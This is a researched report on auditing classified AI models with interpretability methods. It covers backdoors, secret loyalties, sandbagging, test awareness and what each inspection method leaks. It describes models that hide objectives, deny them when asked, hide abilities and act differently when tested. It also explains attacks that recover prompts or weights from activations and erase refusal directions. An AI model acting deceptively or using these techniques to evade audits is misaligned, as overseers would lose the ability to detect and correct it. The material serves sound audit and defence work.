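# Interpretability audits of classified and export-controlled AI models

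## What an interpretability audit is and what secrecy changes

An interpretability audit is an examination of an AI model's internal workings by people charged with finding hidden faults or confirming stated properties. It is roughly like reviewing the source code of ordinary software, except that a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has no readable code that sets out its behaviour. Its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that a training program adjusts little by little until the model predicts its training data well. Those data are mostly text, starting with web pages, books and code, followed by smaller sets of chosen conversations and documents in a later stage called fine-tuning. When someone sends the finished model a prompt, the computer combines it with the weights, layer after layer, producing intermediate numbers called activations. Unlike the weights,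 which stay the same from one prompt to the next, the activations change with every word and disappear after the run unless someone records them.

A whole model can fit on a phone. Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, puts one copy of Llama 3.1 70B, a mid-sized model that Meta gives away, at about 130 gigabytes. Anyone who copies that file has the model, so developers guard the weights of their best systems even when no government secrets are involved.

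Researchers regularly audit models that anyone can download. Audits are harder when a government has classified the weights, the data or the results, or when export law limits who may handle them. The auditors may then need clearances and a locked room, and outside experts cannot repeat their work. Nobody appears to have publicly described a complete interpretability audit under those conditions, although commercial models have run on classified American networks since at least 2025.

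### What auditors look for

Most testing of AI models uses black-box access, in which testers type prompts and read the answers. White-box access adds the weights, the activations or the gradients (the signals a training program uses to work out each adjustment). It is worth having because some faults show up in answers only rarely, or only for someone who already knows where to look.

A backdoor is the simplest of these faults. Someone who can tamper with the training data pairs a trigger, such as an odd phrase, with an unwanted behaviour, and the model works normally until the trigger appears. Souly and colleagues, cited in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), found that around 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights.

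Loyalty to an undisclosed party is harder to identify, because neither the trigger nor the resulting behaviour has to be fixed in advance. Lamerton and Roger built a narrow version to test whether auditors would catch it. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen 2.5, another freely available model, on about 60,000 invented conversations. The models were meant to urge users with extreme views towards violence or sabotage favouring one particular politician, and otherwise to act as standard assistants. They did this in about 70% of new conversations that met those conditions, and in at most 1% of conversations involving a different politician.

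The audit that followed used only black-box methods. Five prompting techniques, with 30 responses each per model, found nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about. Knowing the circumstances that activated the loyalty did not help. Even when the auditor knew the name, the best technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of one model's responses, and most did far worse. Reading the training data worked much better. A second language model, asked to rate samples of the training conversations, picked out poisoned ones even where they made up only about 3% of the set, though it raised more false alarms as their share fell. This method may be hard to use on a classified model, because the agency may refuse to hand over the training data.

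Hidden objectives are a wider category. They are aims that training has built into a model, on purpose or by accident, and that its answers do not reveal. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models for auditors to practise on, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours. Some behaviours were mild, such as flattery, while others included opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

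Auditors also look for capabilities that a model has but conceals under test, which is usually called sandbagging. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a memo from the safety organisation Apollo Research, lists sandbagging among the behaviours that the US military and intelligence agencies should test for, along with sabotage, covert reporting and attempts by a model to copy out its own weights. It warns that failing to find such behaviour does not prove its absence. In May 2026 Apollo argued that evaluators now need white-box access, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it.

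So far, looking inside a model does not settle whether it has a hidden behaviour. In AuditBench, an automated investigator with only a chat interface identified the implanted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool, which used a helper model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised that to 58.0%. White-box tools helped on some models and did little on others, and one of them cut the success rate to 22.3%. The black-box gains came mostly from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The gains largely vanished on models that had learned from demonstrations and then had the tougher of two kinds of training against confession, which are probably closer to what a competent saboteur would produce. Interpretability has done better elsewhere. Lamerton and Roger report that Marks and colleagues recovered hidden objectives from activations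 in cases where direct questioning never worked. A sensible audit would use black-box access, white-box access and the training data, and secrecy can take away any of the three.

### Levels, compartments and need-to-know

The United States has three levels of classified information, according to the German broadcaster DW: confidential, secret and top secret. The level depends on how much harm disclosure could do to national security, from "damage" for confidential information to "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret. Specially designated officials first classify the information, and anyone who later reuses it must carry the marking forward.

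There are hundreds of these officials. In an August notice, the Pentagon complained that the system had outdated documentation, high error rates and frequent over-classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). In October the deputy defense secretary ordered a small trial of an AI-aided tool that could eventually become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. Officials might then use the tool to help decide how to classify an auditor's findings about an AI model.

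A clearance at the right level only makes a person eligible to see classified material. The holder must also have a need-to-know, which means that a particular task requires that particular material. Some information is also held in compartments, which are open only to named people, whatever their clearance. An auditor with a top-secret clearance could therefore be allowed to inspect a model that analysts had tuned on satellite reports, but not to see the part of its training data that came from human informants.

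Models fit badly into this scheme because documents can be restricted separately, but training blends all the data into the same weights. In an interview summarised in Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, said that if the whole department shares one model trained on classified data, staff could get information out of it that they aren't cleared to see. The cautious response would be to treat the weights as being as sensitive as the most sensitive training data, which would also reduce the number of people who could audit them.

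Under the Atomic Energy Act, data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and about the production of the nuclear material for them, are Restricted Data. Unlike other classified information, they are secret from the moment they exist, without an official's decision, and remain secret until the government removes them from the category. On a literal reading, a model that derived a true and still-secret detail of bomb design would create Restricted Data by printing it, even if every document in its training set was public. No court appears to have ruled on that.

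Export control law is separate, and restricts the transfer of listed technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals whether or not the technology is classified.

### Secret weights, secret data, secret findings

Any of three things about a "classified model" can be secret while the other two are open, though people often use the term as if it referred to a single secret.

The weights may be the only restricted part of an audit. For example, a company might train a powerful model on public web text, and the government might then forbid it to send the weights abroad. Auditors could still use published test questions and publish a report that they found no backdoor. The restriction would only limit who could access the weights and where.

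Training or test data can also be secret when the model is not. An agency could test Llama, whose weights anyone can download, on classified questions about weapons design and release the overall score but not the questions. A real example comes close to this for training data. The three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, hold data that they cannot easily share even with one another. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) describes how they built a joint prototype without moving the data. Each laboratory trained a copy of the model on its own data, then software averaged the resulting weights into one model and sent it back for the next round. The data stay separate only to the extent that the model cannot reproduce them, which the laboratories are still researching.

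An audit's findings may need to be secret even when the model's weights and the data are public. For example, a university team studying an open model with public tests might find a phrase that makes it give false answers. If a military command is using the same model to sort intelligence reports, the phrase is the only sensitive item. An adversary can also piece together sensitive information from fragments that were each harmless enough to declassify, as Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence. An audit report that leaves out the phrase but names the layer, the topic and the test set might therefore help an adversary work out the phrase.

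The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A locked room protects the weights but doesn't prevent leaks through a careless summary. Withholding the findings protects a fielded system, but it also prevents everyone else who runs the same model from learning about the fault. Training on classified data would make the weights secret because of the data, and many of the findings secret because of both.

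### Classified models in late 2026

The first well-known case was Anthropic's Claude, which reached the military's classified networks inside software from the contractor Palantir, including Maven, a platform for finding and ranking targets. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of this year's campaign against Iran. However, in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn likens the deployment to a chatbot rather than a free-roaming agent, with Claude sitting on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places. In August 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a Los Alamos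 supercomputer that had moved to a classified network earlier that year. The agency called this a first for a government machine of that kind (NNSA, 2025).

On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, expanded the group of companies supplying AI to its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that will deploy their technology there: SpaceX (which now owns Elon Musk's xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The networks are Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Some of the companies were still settling their contracts that day.

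Anthropic was not on the list. It had insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department refused the terms and designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic has fought in court. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, estimated that the transfer of classified work away from Anthropic was about 90% complete and expected it to finish that month. By then, Maven's users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The break may never have been total, since Breaking Defense noted in May that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model despite the ban.

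Some versions are also tuned for the military, though most press coverage of them is about unclassified work. At the end of August, the Pentagon added special versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform, for some 3 million military and civilian staff, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. The military's ChatGPT first went through months of security testing, and Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that it is approved for unclassified work. Officials want to go beyond that, and Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the department's AI office, spoke of bringing the platform and more models to Impact Levels 6 and 7 in Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

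Outsiders know little about what the tuning changes. One hint is a contract document, obtained by Biddle (2026) for *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, in which the Pentagon sought a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was draft wording that it rejected. A government lawyer first confirmed to Biddle that the document was the signed contract, then hours later told him to disregard the confirmation. Whatever the contract contains, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a clean audit of the commercial model provides little evidence about a tuned copy on a classified network, and someone has to inspect the copy in use.

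Users can put classified material in a model's prompt on the classified networks, though not currently on GenAI.mil. Doing so does not change the model's weights. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported a plan to go further and let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in accredited data centres, where technicians would bring a copy of the model together with the data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The department planned to first measure how well models did with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

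No public evidence shows that training a large commercial model on classified data has begun. The nearest activity is at the nuclear laboratories, but the public evidence does not show classified training there either. In December 2025 an official of the National Nuclear Security Administration described such training as a future need, telling Sandia Lab News that the agency "is going to need" a lasting capability to train on its classified datasets. In slides from August 2026, Carlson lists the training material as scientific papers from a public archive and the three laboratories' own data. He calls the laboratories' data proprietary and gives no sign that any of it was classified. An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes fine-tuning as already happening inside isolated government laboratories, but it is too general to be strong evidence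 about any particular programme. The Pentagon could have started without announcing it, but until better evidence appears, training a large commercial model on classified data is best treated as a plan.

### Who wants what from an audit

The developer wants to sell to the government without losing control of the model's weights, its most valuable file. It sees both an auditor with full access to the weights and the government's data centre as leak risks. Developers also care, to different degrees, about what the customer does with the model. An audit could help a company show that its product is sound, or reveal that the customer has altered it.

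The government user wants a model that works and follows instructions. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, Michael told technology executives in February that the military wanted models at every classification level, and the department was pressing for them without the companies' usual restrictions. Fortune (2026) reports that he also worries a rogue developer might "poison the model" so that it fails the military on purpose or ignores instructions. This fear of backdoors gives the Pentagon a self-interested reason to want its models inspected by someone other than the company that made them.

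The Pentagon's strategy leaves little time for audits, because it calls for fielding new models within 30 days of release. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 makes assurance, the work of showing that a system is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. Yet Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum named no office to do this work and directed no money to it. Auditors need an employer with the authority to demand access, enough weeks to use it, and permission to report bad news to someone who can act on it, none of which the memorandum guarantees.

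In a July letter to the defense secretary, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, asked for the full terms of the eight agreements, the safeguards in them and the internal testing that the department uses to compare models. She asked for unclassified answers as far as practicable. A classified briefing would inform a few legislators, who could not then discuss it in open debate.

Members of the public want some assurance that the systems are lawful and safe, but they are in a weaker position because they have no clearance and no right to a briefing. For *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) needed a lawsuit to get more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. If contracts are that hard to obtain, audit reports are unlikely to be released voluntarily.

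Allied governments that share intelligence or fight alongside American forces have reason to ask whether the models are trustworthy, but over-classification can keep the answer from them. Wallin makes the same point about coalition operations in general. Rival governments would like the weights or, failing that, a list of the models' faults. They also follow the public record. Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis of the May agreements, *Drawing the Line* (2026), within six weeks.

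## What each inspection method needs and what it gives away

Auditors can choose from about half a dozen methods for inspecting the internals of a classified model. Each method needs particular material from whoever holds the model, and each produces results that the auditors will want to record or take away, from a single score to gigabytes of numbers. Any of these results can contain secret information, often in a form that a security officer would not recognise. For example, an outsider can sometimes reconstruct an intelligence report from a list of decimals derived from it.

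In most of the methods, the auditor first runs text through the model and records the activations at one or more layers. For every token (a word or a piece of one), each layer outputs a vector, or list of numbers. In Llama 3.3 70B, the open model from which Sheshadri and colleagues made their 56 practice models, each vector has 8,192 numbers and there are 80 layers. A thousand tokens, or about two pages of text, therefore produce some 655 million numbers across all layers, which take up 1.3 gigabytes. The methods differ in how much they reduce this data, and the risk of a leak depends largely on how much remains.

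### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as deception. The auditor collects labeled texts, such as true and false statements, and records the activation vector *a* for each at a chosen layer. A standard statistical fit then finds weights *w* and an offset *b* such that *w·a + b* is high for false statements and low for true ones. To score a new answer, the auditor computes *w·a + b* from its activations.

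A probe's score reveals very little. The probe is more sensitive, because its direction, *w*, depends on the labelled texts. If those texts were classified, a cautious reviewer would probably classify *w* too, although recovering a particular text from a single averaged direction seems very hard. A saboteur could also use a published probe to train a model to evade it.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested probes on a fault that nobody had planted for the experiment. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The Qwen3 models often answer questions on these subjects falsely but occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge. Probes trained on unrelated data about truthfulness identified the false answers well. Asking the censored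 model to grade its own answers worked about as well, and came close to the upper bound set by an uncensored model, but the probes needed less compute.

### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many features using two small layers. The first turns the activation vector *a* into a much longer list, *f* = ReLU(*Ea + c*), where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The second approximates the original vector as *Df + d*. Training brings this approximation close to the original while keeping nearly all the entries of *f* at zero. Each entry of *f* is a feature, which ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as French text or discussion of regulation.

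Training an autoencoder takes activations from a very large body of text. Researchers have published ready-made autoencoders for a few open models, and Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used such models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. Nobody publishes one for a secret model, so the auditors would have to train their own inside a secure facility or borrow one made for the model's open parent, which might no longer fit.

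The features are initially numbered but unlabeled. As Cywiński and colleagues describe, people interpret them by reading the passages that activate them most strongly, looking up the tokens closest to them, or asking a language model to describe them. This is harmless with public text, but a label based on classified text can itself reveal classified information.

In an invented example, a navy has tuned a model on classified patrol reports. An auditor runs a sample of the reports through the model and finds that one feature responds strongly to thirty passages, all describing submarines turning back because a certain sonar fails in warm, shallow water. An accurate label for the feature, "this sonar fails in warm, shallow water", would reveal the most sensitive fact in all thirty passages without quoting any of them. A full list of such labels would be an index to the navy's secrets.

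The auditor could label the features from public text instead. But feature 20,417 might barely respond to anything public, or might get a label as vague as "marine equipment". The result would be safe to release but would lack the detail needed to tell a fault from ordinary specialist knowledge. If a language model writes the labels from classified passages, it has to run on a network cleared for them. This leak follows from how people make the labels, but nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated it on a model trained on secret text.

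### Steering

Steering means changing activations during a run to see how the model's behaviour changes. The auditor writes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as an honest and a dishonest reply to the same question, and subtracts one set of activations from the other to get a steering vector. During a later run, the auditor adds the vector to the model's activations and compares the altered answer with the normal one. AuditBench (Sheshadri et al.) added the vector at layer 40, for every token. The auditor needs permission to change activations in the running model as well as read them.

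The output is ordinary text, which a security reviewer can at least read. But the method is meant to make the model write things it would otherwise hold back, and a model tuned on secret documents could reproduce passages from them. A leaked vector can be dangerous too. Casademunt and colleagues describe a related technique called abliteration, which finds the direction in a model's activations associated with refusal and erases it from the weights. If an agency ran a tuned version of an open model, a leaked refusal direction would help anyone with similar weights switch off the refusals.

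Steering can also mislead the auditor. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered their models towards honesty, the models often produced false confessions of faults, and the automated investigator wasted effort on them. An auditor would need to steer a clean model in the same way and discount any faults that also appeared in its confessions.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how much a small change in each of a model's weights would raise or lower a chosen score, usually the training error on some text. Auditors use gradients to search for prompts that bring out a behaviour, to trace which activations mattered to an answer, and to fine-tune a copy of the model as a test. Auditors need the weights (or an interface that computes on the weights for them), some text and a score. The output can be as large as the model, with one number per weight.

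Raw gradients can reveal the text of a prompt. A linear layer computes *h = Wx + b*, where *x* is the input. If *g* is the derivative of the score with respect to the layer's first output, then by the chain rule the gradient for the first row of *W* is *g* times *x*, and the gradient for the first entry of *b* is *g*. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives the exact input *x*, as long as *g* is not zero. If *x* encodes the words of a prompt, the attacker can use it to look them up.

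When a batch contains many tokens, the products add together and simple division no longer works, but attackers have other methods. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes how an attacker who can tamper with a layer can direct different samples to different outputs and so recover a whole batch. The attack targets federated fine-tuning, the general kind of joint training that the American nuclear weapons laboratories have prototyped. *Gradient Inversion Transcript* (2025) instead works backwards through a network, using the gradients and weights to estimate each layer's input in turn. An auditor should therefore handle gradients computed on a classified text as carefully as the text itself.

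### How raw activations give away prompts and weights

Activations can also give away the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that in models of the usual chatbot design, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. The paper uses this result to develop a method for recovering prompts. The activations at the first position depend only on the first token, so an attacker can try candidate tokens until one reproduces those activations. The attacker then keeps that token fixed and repeats the search for the second position, continuing until the whole prompt is recovered.

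Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a variant on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. With their most thorough settings, they exactly recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token snippets of web text. The earlier method did better in their comparison, recovering all 100 snippets at under a second per token. The new method's errors were mostly in common function words, and it recovered content words almost perfectly. It would therefore probably recover the names and places in a classified prompt.

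Both methods require the model's weights, so the danger is greatest when the weights are public. If an agency tests Llama on classified questions and releases the activations but withholds the questions, others can probably recover the questions from the activations.

Activations can also reveal the weights. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix *W*. If an auditor records many inputs as the columns of a matrix *X* and the matching outputs as the columns of *Y*, then *Y = WX*, and someone who has *X* and *Y* can solve for *W*.

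Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the rows of its weight matrix *W* are (2, 1) and (0, 3). An attacker can recover *W* from two input vectors and their outputs. The input (1, 0) gives (2, 0), the first column of *W*, and the input (0, 1) gives (1, 3), the second column. Any other pair of inputs also works, unless one is a multiple of the other, but the attacker then has to compute *W = YX*⁻¹, where the columns of *X* are the inputs and the columns of *Y* are the outputs. With only the input (1, 0) and its output, the second column of *W* could be anything.

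An attacker generally needs *d* independent inputs to recover the weights of a layer that takes in *d* numbers. Many layers in Llama 3.3 70B take in 8,192 numbers. Each token supplies one input vector, so a document of about 6,000 words could in principle be enough. In practice, some of the vectors would be nearly identical, and small rounding errors would then cause large errors in the recovered weights, so an attacker would want many more vectors.

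Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, carried out such an attack on two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-70m. They targeted an encrypted service that shows users the activations in shuffled order, which its designers had thought safe. Li and colleagues sent the same prompt repeatedly, used tiny rounding differences to align the shuffled activations, and then solved for the weights. They estimated that the queries cost less than a dollar. The stolen GPT-2 was clearly worse than the original at predicting text, but a few minutes of fine-tuning closed nearly all of the gap.

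Both models are tiny by current standards, and Li and colleagues say that accuracy falls as models grow. Nobody has shown this attack working on a model as large as those the Pentagon uses. But an auditor with unshuffled activations could skip the hardest step. Releasing a layer's outputs but never its inputs would block the direct calculation. So would releasing fewer independent vectors than the layer's width, though even a few vectors would reveal something about the weights. An egress limit, which restricts what may leave the place where an audit runs, would therefore have to cap the number of vectors as well as bytes.

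### Comparing versions and searching the training data

To compare a model before and after fine-tuning, the auditor needs both versions. The auditor runs the same texts through each, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and studies the difference. If the fine-tuning taught the model one narrow thing, the difference tends to indicate what that was. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment by Minder and colleagues in which a language model that examined such differences inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than methods that only prompted the fine-tuned model.

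Comparing a military model with its commercial version can show what the extra training changed, which would be as useful to a foreign intelligence service as to an auditor. The military versions of ChatGPT and Grok differ from the commercial ones in their extra training, and even a one-line summary of that training might reveal what the armed forces want to know about. The company holds one version and the agency may hold the only copy of the other, so to compare them, one has to hand over its file or both have to trust a third party.

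The method also has a technical weakness. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internals. A fault that emerged gradually during general training might leave no such mark.

Searching the training data requires no access to the model. The auditor, or a language model working for the auditor, reads the data and flags suspicious items. In the study of secret loyalties, the ratings that worked well came from samples of only 100 conversations from each training set. Five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned when an eighth of the data was poisoned, and one in three when the share was about 3%. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged sample is enough to start an investigation, which seems fair, but they also warn that a careful attacker could teach the model the same behavior through data that looks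 innocent.

Using a model to search the training data exposes that data more directly than any other method, because the output is a set of passages copied from it. The auditors could limit their outside reports to document numbers and counts, but someone with the right clearance and a need-to-know would still have to read the flagged passages. The search model would also have to run on the classified network.

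### What the auditing games found

Casper and colleagues made the general case for internal access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). The best-known test is described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was a kind of reward hacking, which means seeking a high score from the training process instead of doing the task properly. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found it.

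The auditors had varying access, and Lamerton and Roger credit sparse autoencoders with recovering the objective, so inspecting a model's internals can work. But this was one model with one objective, and three successes out of four are not enough on their own to establish how much interpretability contributed.

Later tests, in which auditors examine models with deliberately planted flaws, have been less encouraging. In AuditBench, black-box tools did best. Internal tools helped mainly on the easiest group of models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made results slightly worse on models given the tougher training against confession.

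There were individual successes. One model had a hidden bias against AI regulation, and the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with only a chat interface. It found the bias in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools. The investigator, a fairly small model, was part of the problem, and a better one might get more from the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a case in which the autoencoder pointed almost directly to a fault in how a model wrote code, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

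*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute with outside partners. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid their abilities in tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as using many double negatives, which the red team had added to confuse the auditors. After 160 hours of work with transcripts, prompts and probes, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than they would have by guessing, on average. The probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models, but they also raised false alarms on the odd habits.

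The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and their score rose to two out of five. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbagging models to full performance. However, training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Another problem with using this method on a classified model is that a correct answer to a secret weapons question is itself secret.

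Lamerton and Roger's work on secret loyalties did not test internal access, though it is often taken as an argument for it. They left it to others to try probes, which had caught simpler backdoors in earlier research. The developer 2vane has since tried them in *LoyalLens*, a small project that trained pairs of models on data that was identical except for about 120 tokens of answers favouring one party. A probe perfectly distinguished the loyal models from their neutral counterparts, even on prompts that never mentioned the favoured party.

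This evidence is weak because the models had fewer than two billion weights and the probe for one party's loyalty did not work for another's. A real auditor would also have no neutral twin to compare with. For a military model, the closest match would be its commercial parent, which would differ from it in far more than 120 tokens.

By contrast, prefilling was the most effective technique in the secret-knowledge study by Cywiński and colleagues, who trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, gave advice that assumed the user was a woman but said it could not know the user's gender. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In two of the three settings, prefilling techniques let the auditor guess the secret more than 90% of the time. Sparse autoencoders and other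 internal tools usually helped, but less than prefilling.

In an earlier draft of the study, internal tools were very effective in the third setting, a word-guessing game. According to the latest version, the fine-tuning data had contained only conversations about the secret word, which left unnaturally clear traces in the activations. When the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, most of the tools' advantage disappeared. Published successes on narrowly trained models may therefore make interpretability look more effective than it is. The study is also limited because the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for and the secrets were simple.

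Black-box methods can also leak information. In AuditBench, one technique asked the model to write the user's side of a conversation. The model had learned to flatter Anthropic's staff, and it revealed this by inventing users who said they worked there. A model fine-tuned on analysts' real questions might invent questions that are just as revealing.

### How much access to ask for

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three levels of access. It ties the levels to a European Union code of practice for general-purpose AI, so they are meant for commercial releases.

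Access Level 1 is black-box access with minimal information, but unlike ordinary customer access, it includes the model's written reasoning and versions without the usual refusals. Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning and the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token. Access Level 3 adds full access to activations and gradients, and a detailed account of the training data. Probes, sparse autoencoders, gradient methods and a proper search of the training data therefore all require Level 3.

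Few outsiders have had access close to Level 3. Charnock and colleagues say that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that many evaluators receive weights for probing and steering, but that these evaluators tend to have close ties to the developer, such as being its employees. Both statements can be true, and they suggest that the government would find few independent auditors with experience of this work. Hardware enclaves may widen access in time, and Trask and colleagues put their overhead at less than 5% of computing power.

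Time is another obstacle. Levels 1 and 2 assume at least 20 working days, or four weeks, which is nearly all of the Pentagon's 30-day window for fielding a new model. Level 3 assumes more, so a Level 3 audit that began on release day would probably finish after the model was in use. Commercial evaluators often get less time than these levels assume, and two had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

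Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) sets out an argument from test awareness that does not depend on the mixed record of the auditing games. In a project with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of its o3 model. Covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks.

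Apollo argues that auditors can't rely on reading a model's reasoning, because models don't always write down their suspicions that they are being tested. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, while its activations showed signs of awareness 6.5% of the time. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect awareness or sandbagging. It also wants them to have access to any version of the model that the developer has steered to reduce test awareness.

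Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in the outcome, and the o3 experiment needed control over the model's reasoning text, not its activations. The argument is still good, though it is stronger for measuring test awareness than for correcting for it. Turning awareness down may change other things about the model, much as steering towards honesty produced false confessions. The argument is especially strong for classified models, because auditors who have never seen real military prompts will write test questions that look artificial. To build a probe that distinguishes tests from real use, they would need examples of real use, which are classified.

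An agency that wants to limit its risk could start with prefilling and probes, which need little compute and return little information, and keep all raw activations and gradients inside the secure facility.

| Method | Access needed | Secrets the output could expose | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Activations, labelled examples | Little from scores; the probe may reflect classified examples and help a saboteur avoid detection | Moderate: good at spotting false answers and simple backdoors, but a deliberate opponent caused false alarms |
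| Sparse autoencoders | Activations from a large body of text | Facts in the training data, through feature labels | Mixed: worked in the 2025 game and in single cases since, but little help on average |
| Steering | Ability to change activations during a run | Text that the model normally withholds; ways to switch off refusals | Mixed: useful against test awareness, but prone to false confessions |
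| Gradient-based methods, including fine-tuning | Weights, or an interface that computes gradients | The text behind the gradients, sometimes word for word | Strong for removing sandbagging, weak for proving it |
| Comparison before and after fine-tuning | Both versions of the model | The subject of the fine-tuning data | Promising, but mostly on narrowly trained models |
| Search of the training data | The data; no access to the model | The data itself | Promising, from very small samples |
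| Black-box prompting, including prefilling | Prompts and answers, with control over the start of the answer | Memorised text and typical user questions | Best in two of the main comparisons, but failed on secret loyalties unless auditors knew the favoured party |

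## Secure facilities and cleared auditors

Auditors who need raw activations or gradients from a classified model have to work where the model is, which in practice means a secure facility. This is an accredited room or building with its own isolated network. The American rules for these facilities were developed with paper files and office computers in mind, but they make most steps of an audit predictable.

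### The room and its network

The strictest rooms are sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which hold intelligence that only named people may see. Intelligence Community Directive 705, issued in 2010, governs them. A technical manual (version 1.5.1, July 2021) specifies the walls, locks, alarms, soundproofing and protection against stray radio signals. An official from the responsible agency inspects and accredits each room. Everyone leaves phones, smartwatches and personal laptops outside.

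A company that wants its own facility is subject to the National Industrial Security Program rule, 32 CFR Part 117, which took effect in 2021. It cannot apply without a sponsor, which must be a government agency or an already cleared contractor, and officials check whether foreigners own or control it. A small audit group would find it easier to use another organization's accredited room, but it would then depend on the agency or company it was auditing for a place to work.

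The network needs separate approval, called an authorization to operate, in which a senior official accepts the risk of running it. The Defense Department's procedure, the Risk Management Framework, is based on a 2022 instruction and uses security controls catalogued by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 the department announced a successor, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which is supposed to be faster and more automated. Intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 503. An audit team would normally try to work under an existing approval, because a new server or unfamiliar software can reopen the review.

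### Bringing in the model and the tools

If the model already runs on the classified network, the agency can copy it to the auditors' machine. Otherwise, the developer supplies the weights on an encrypted drive, and a trained transfer officer scans the files and loads them. A drive that has been connected to a classified system normally stays in the classified environment. Scanning offers limited protection because it looks for known malicious code, and a backdoor in the weights is only a pattern in billions of numbers. Some older model files can also run hidden code as they load, so a careful reviewer would insist on a format that stores only numbers.

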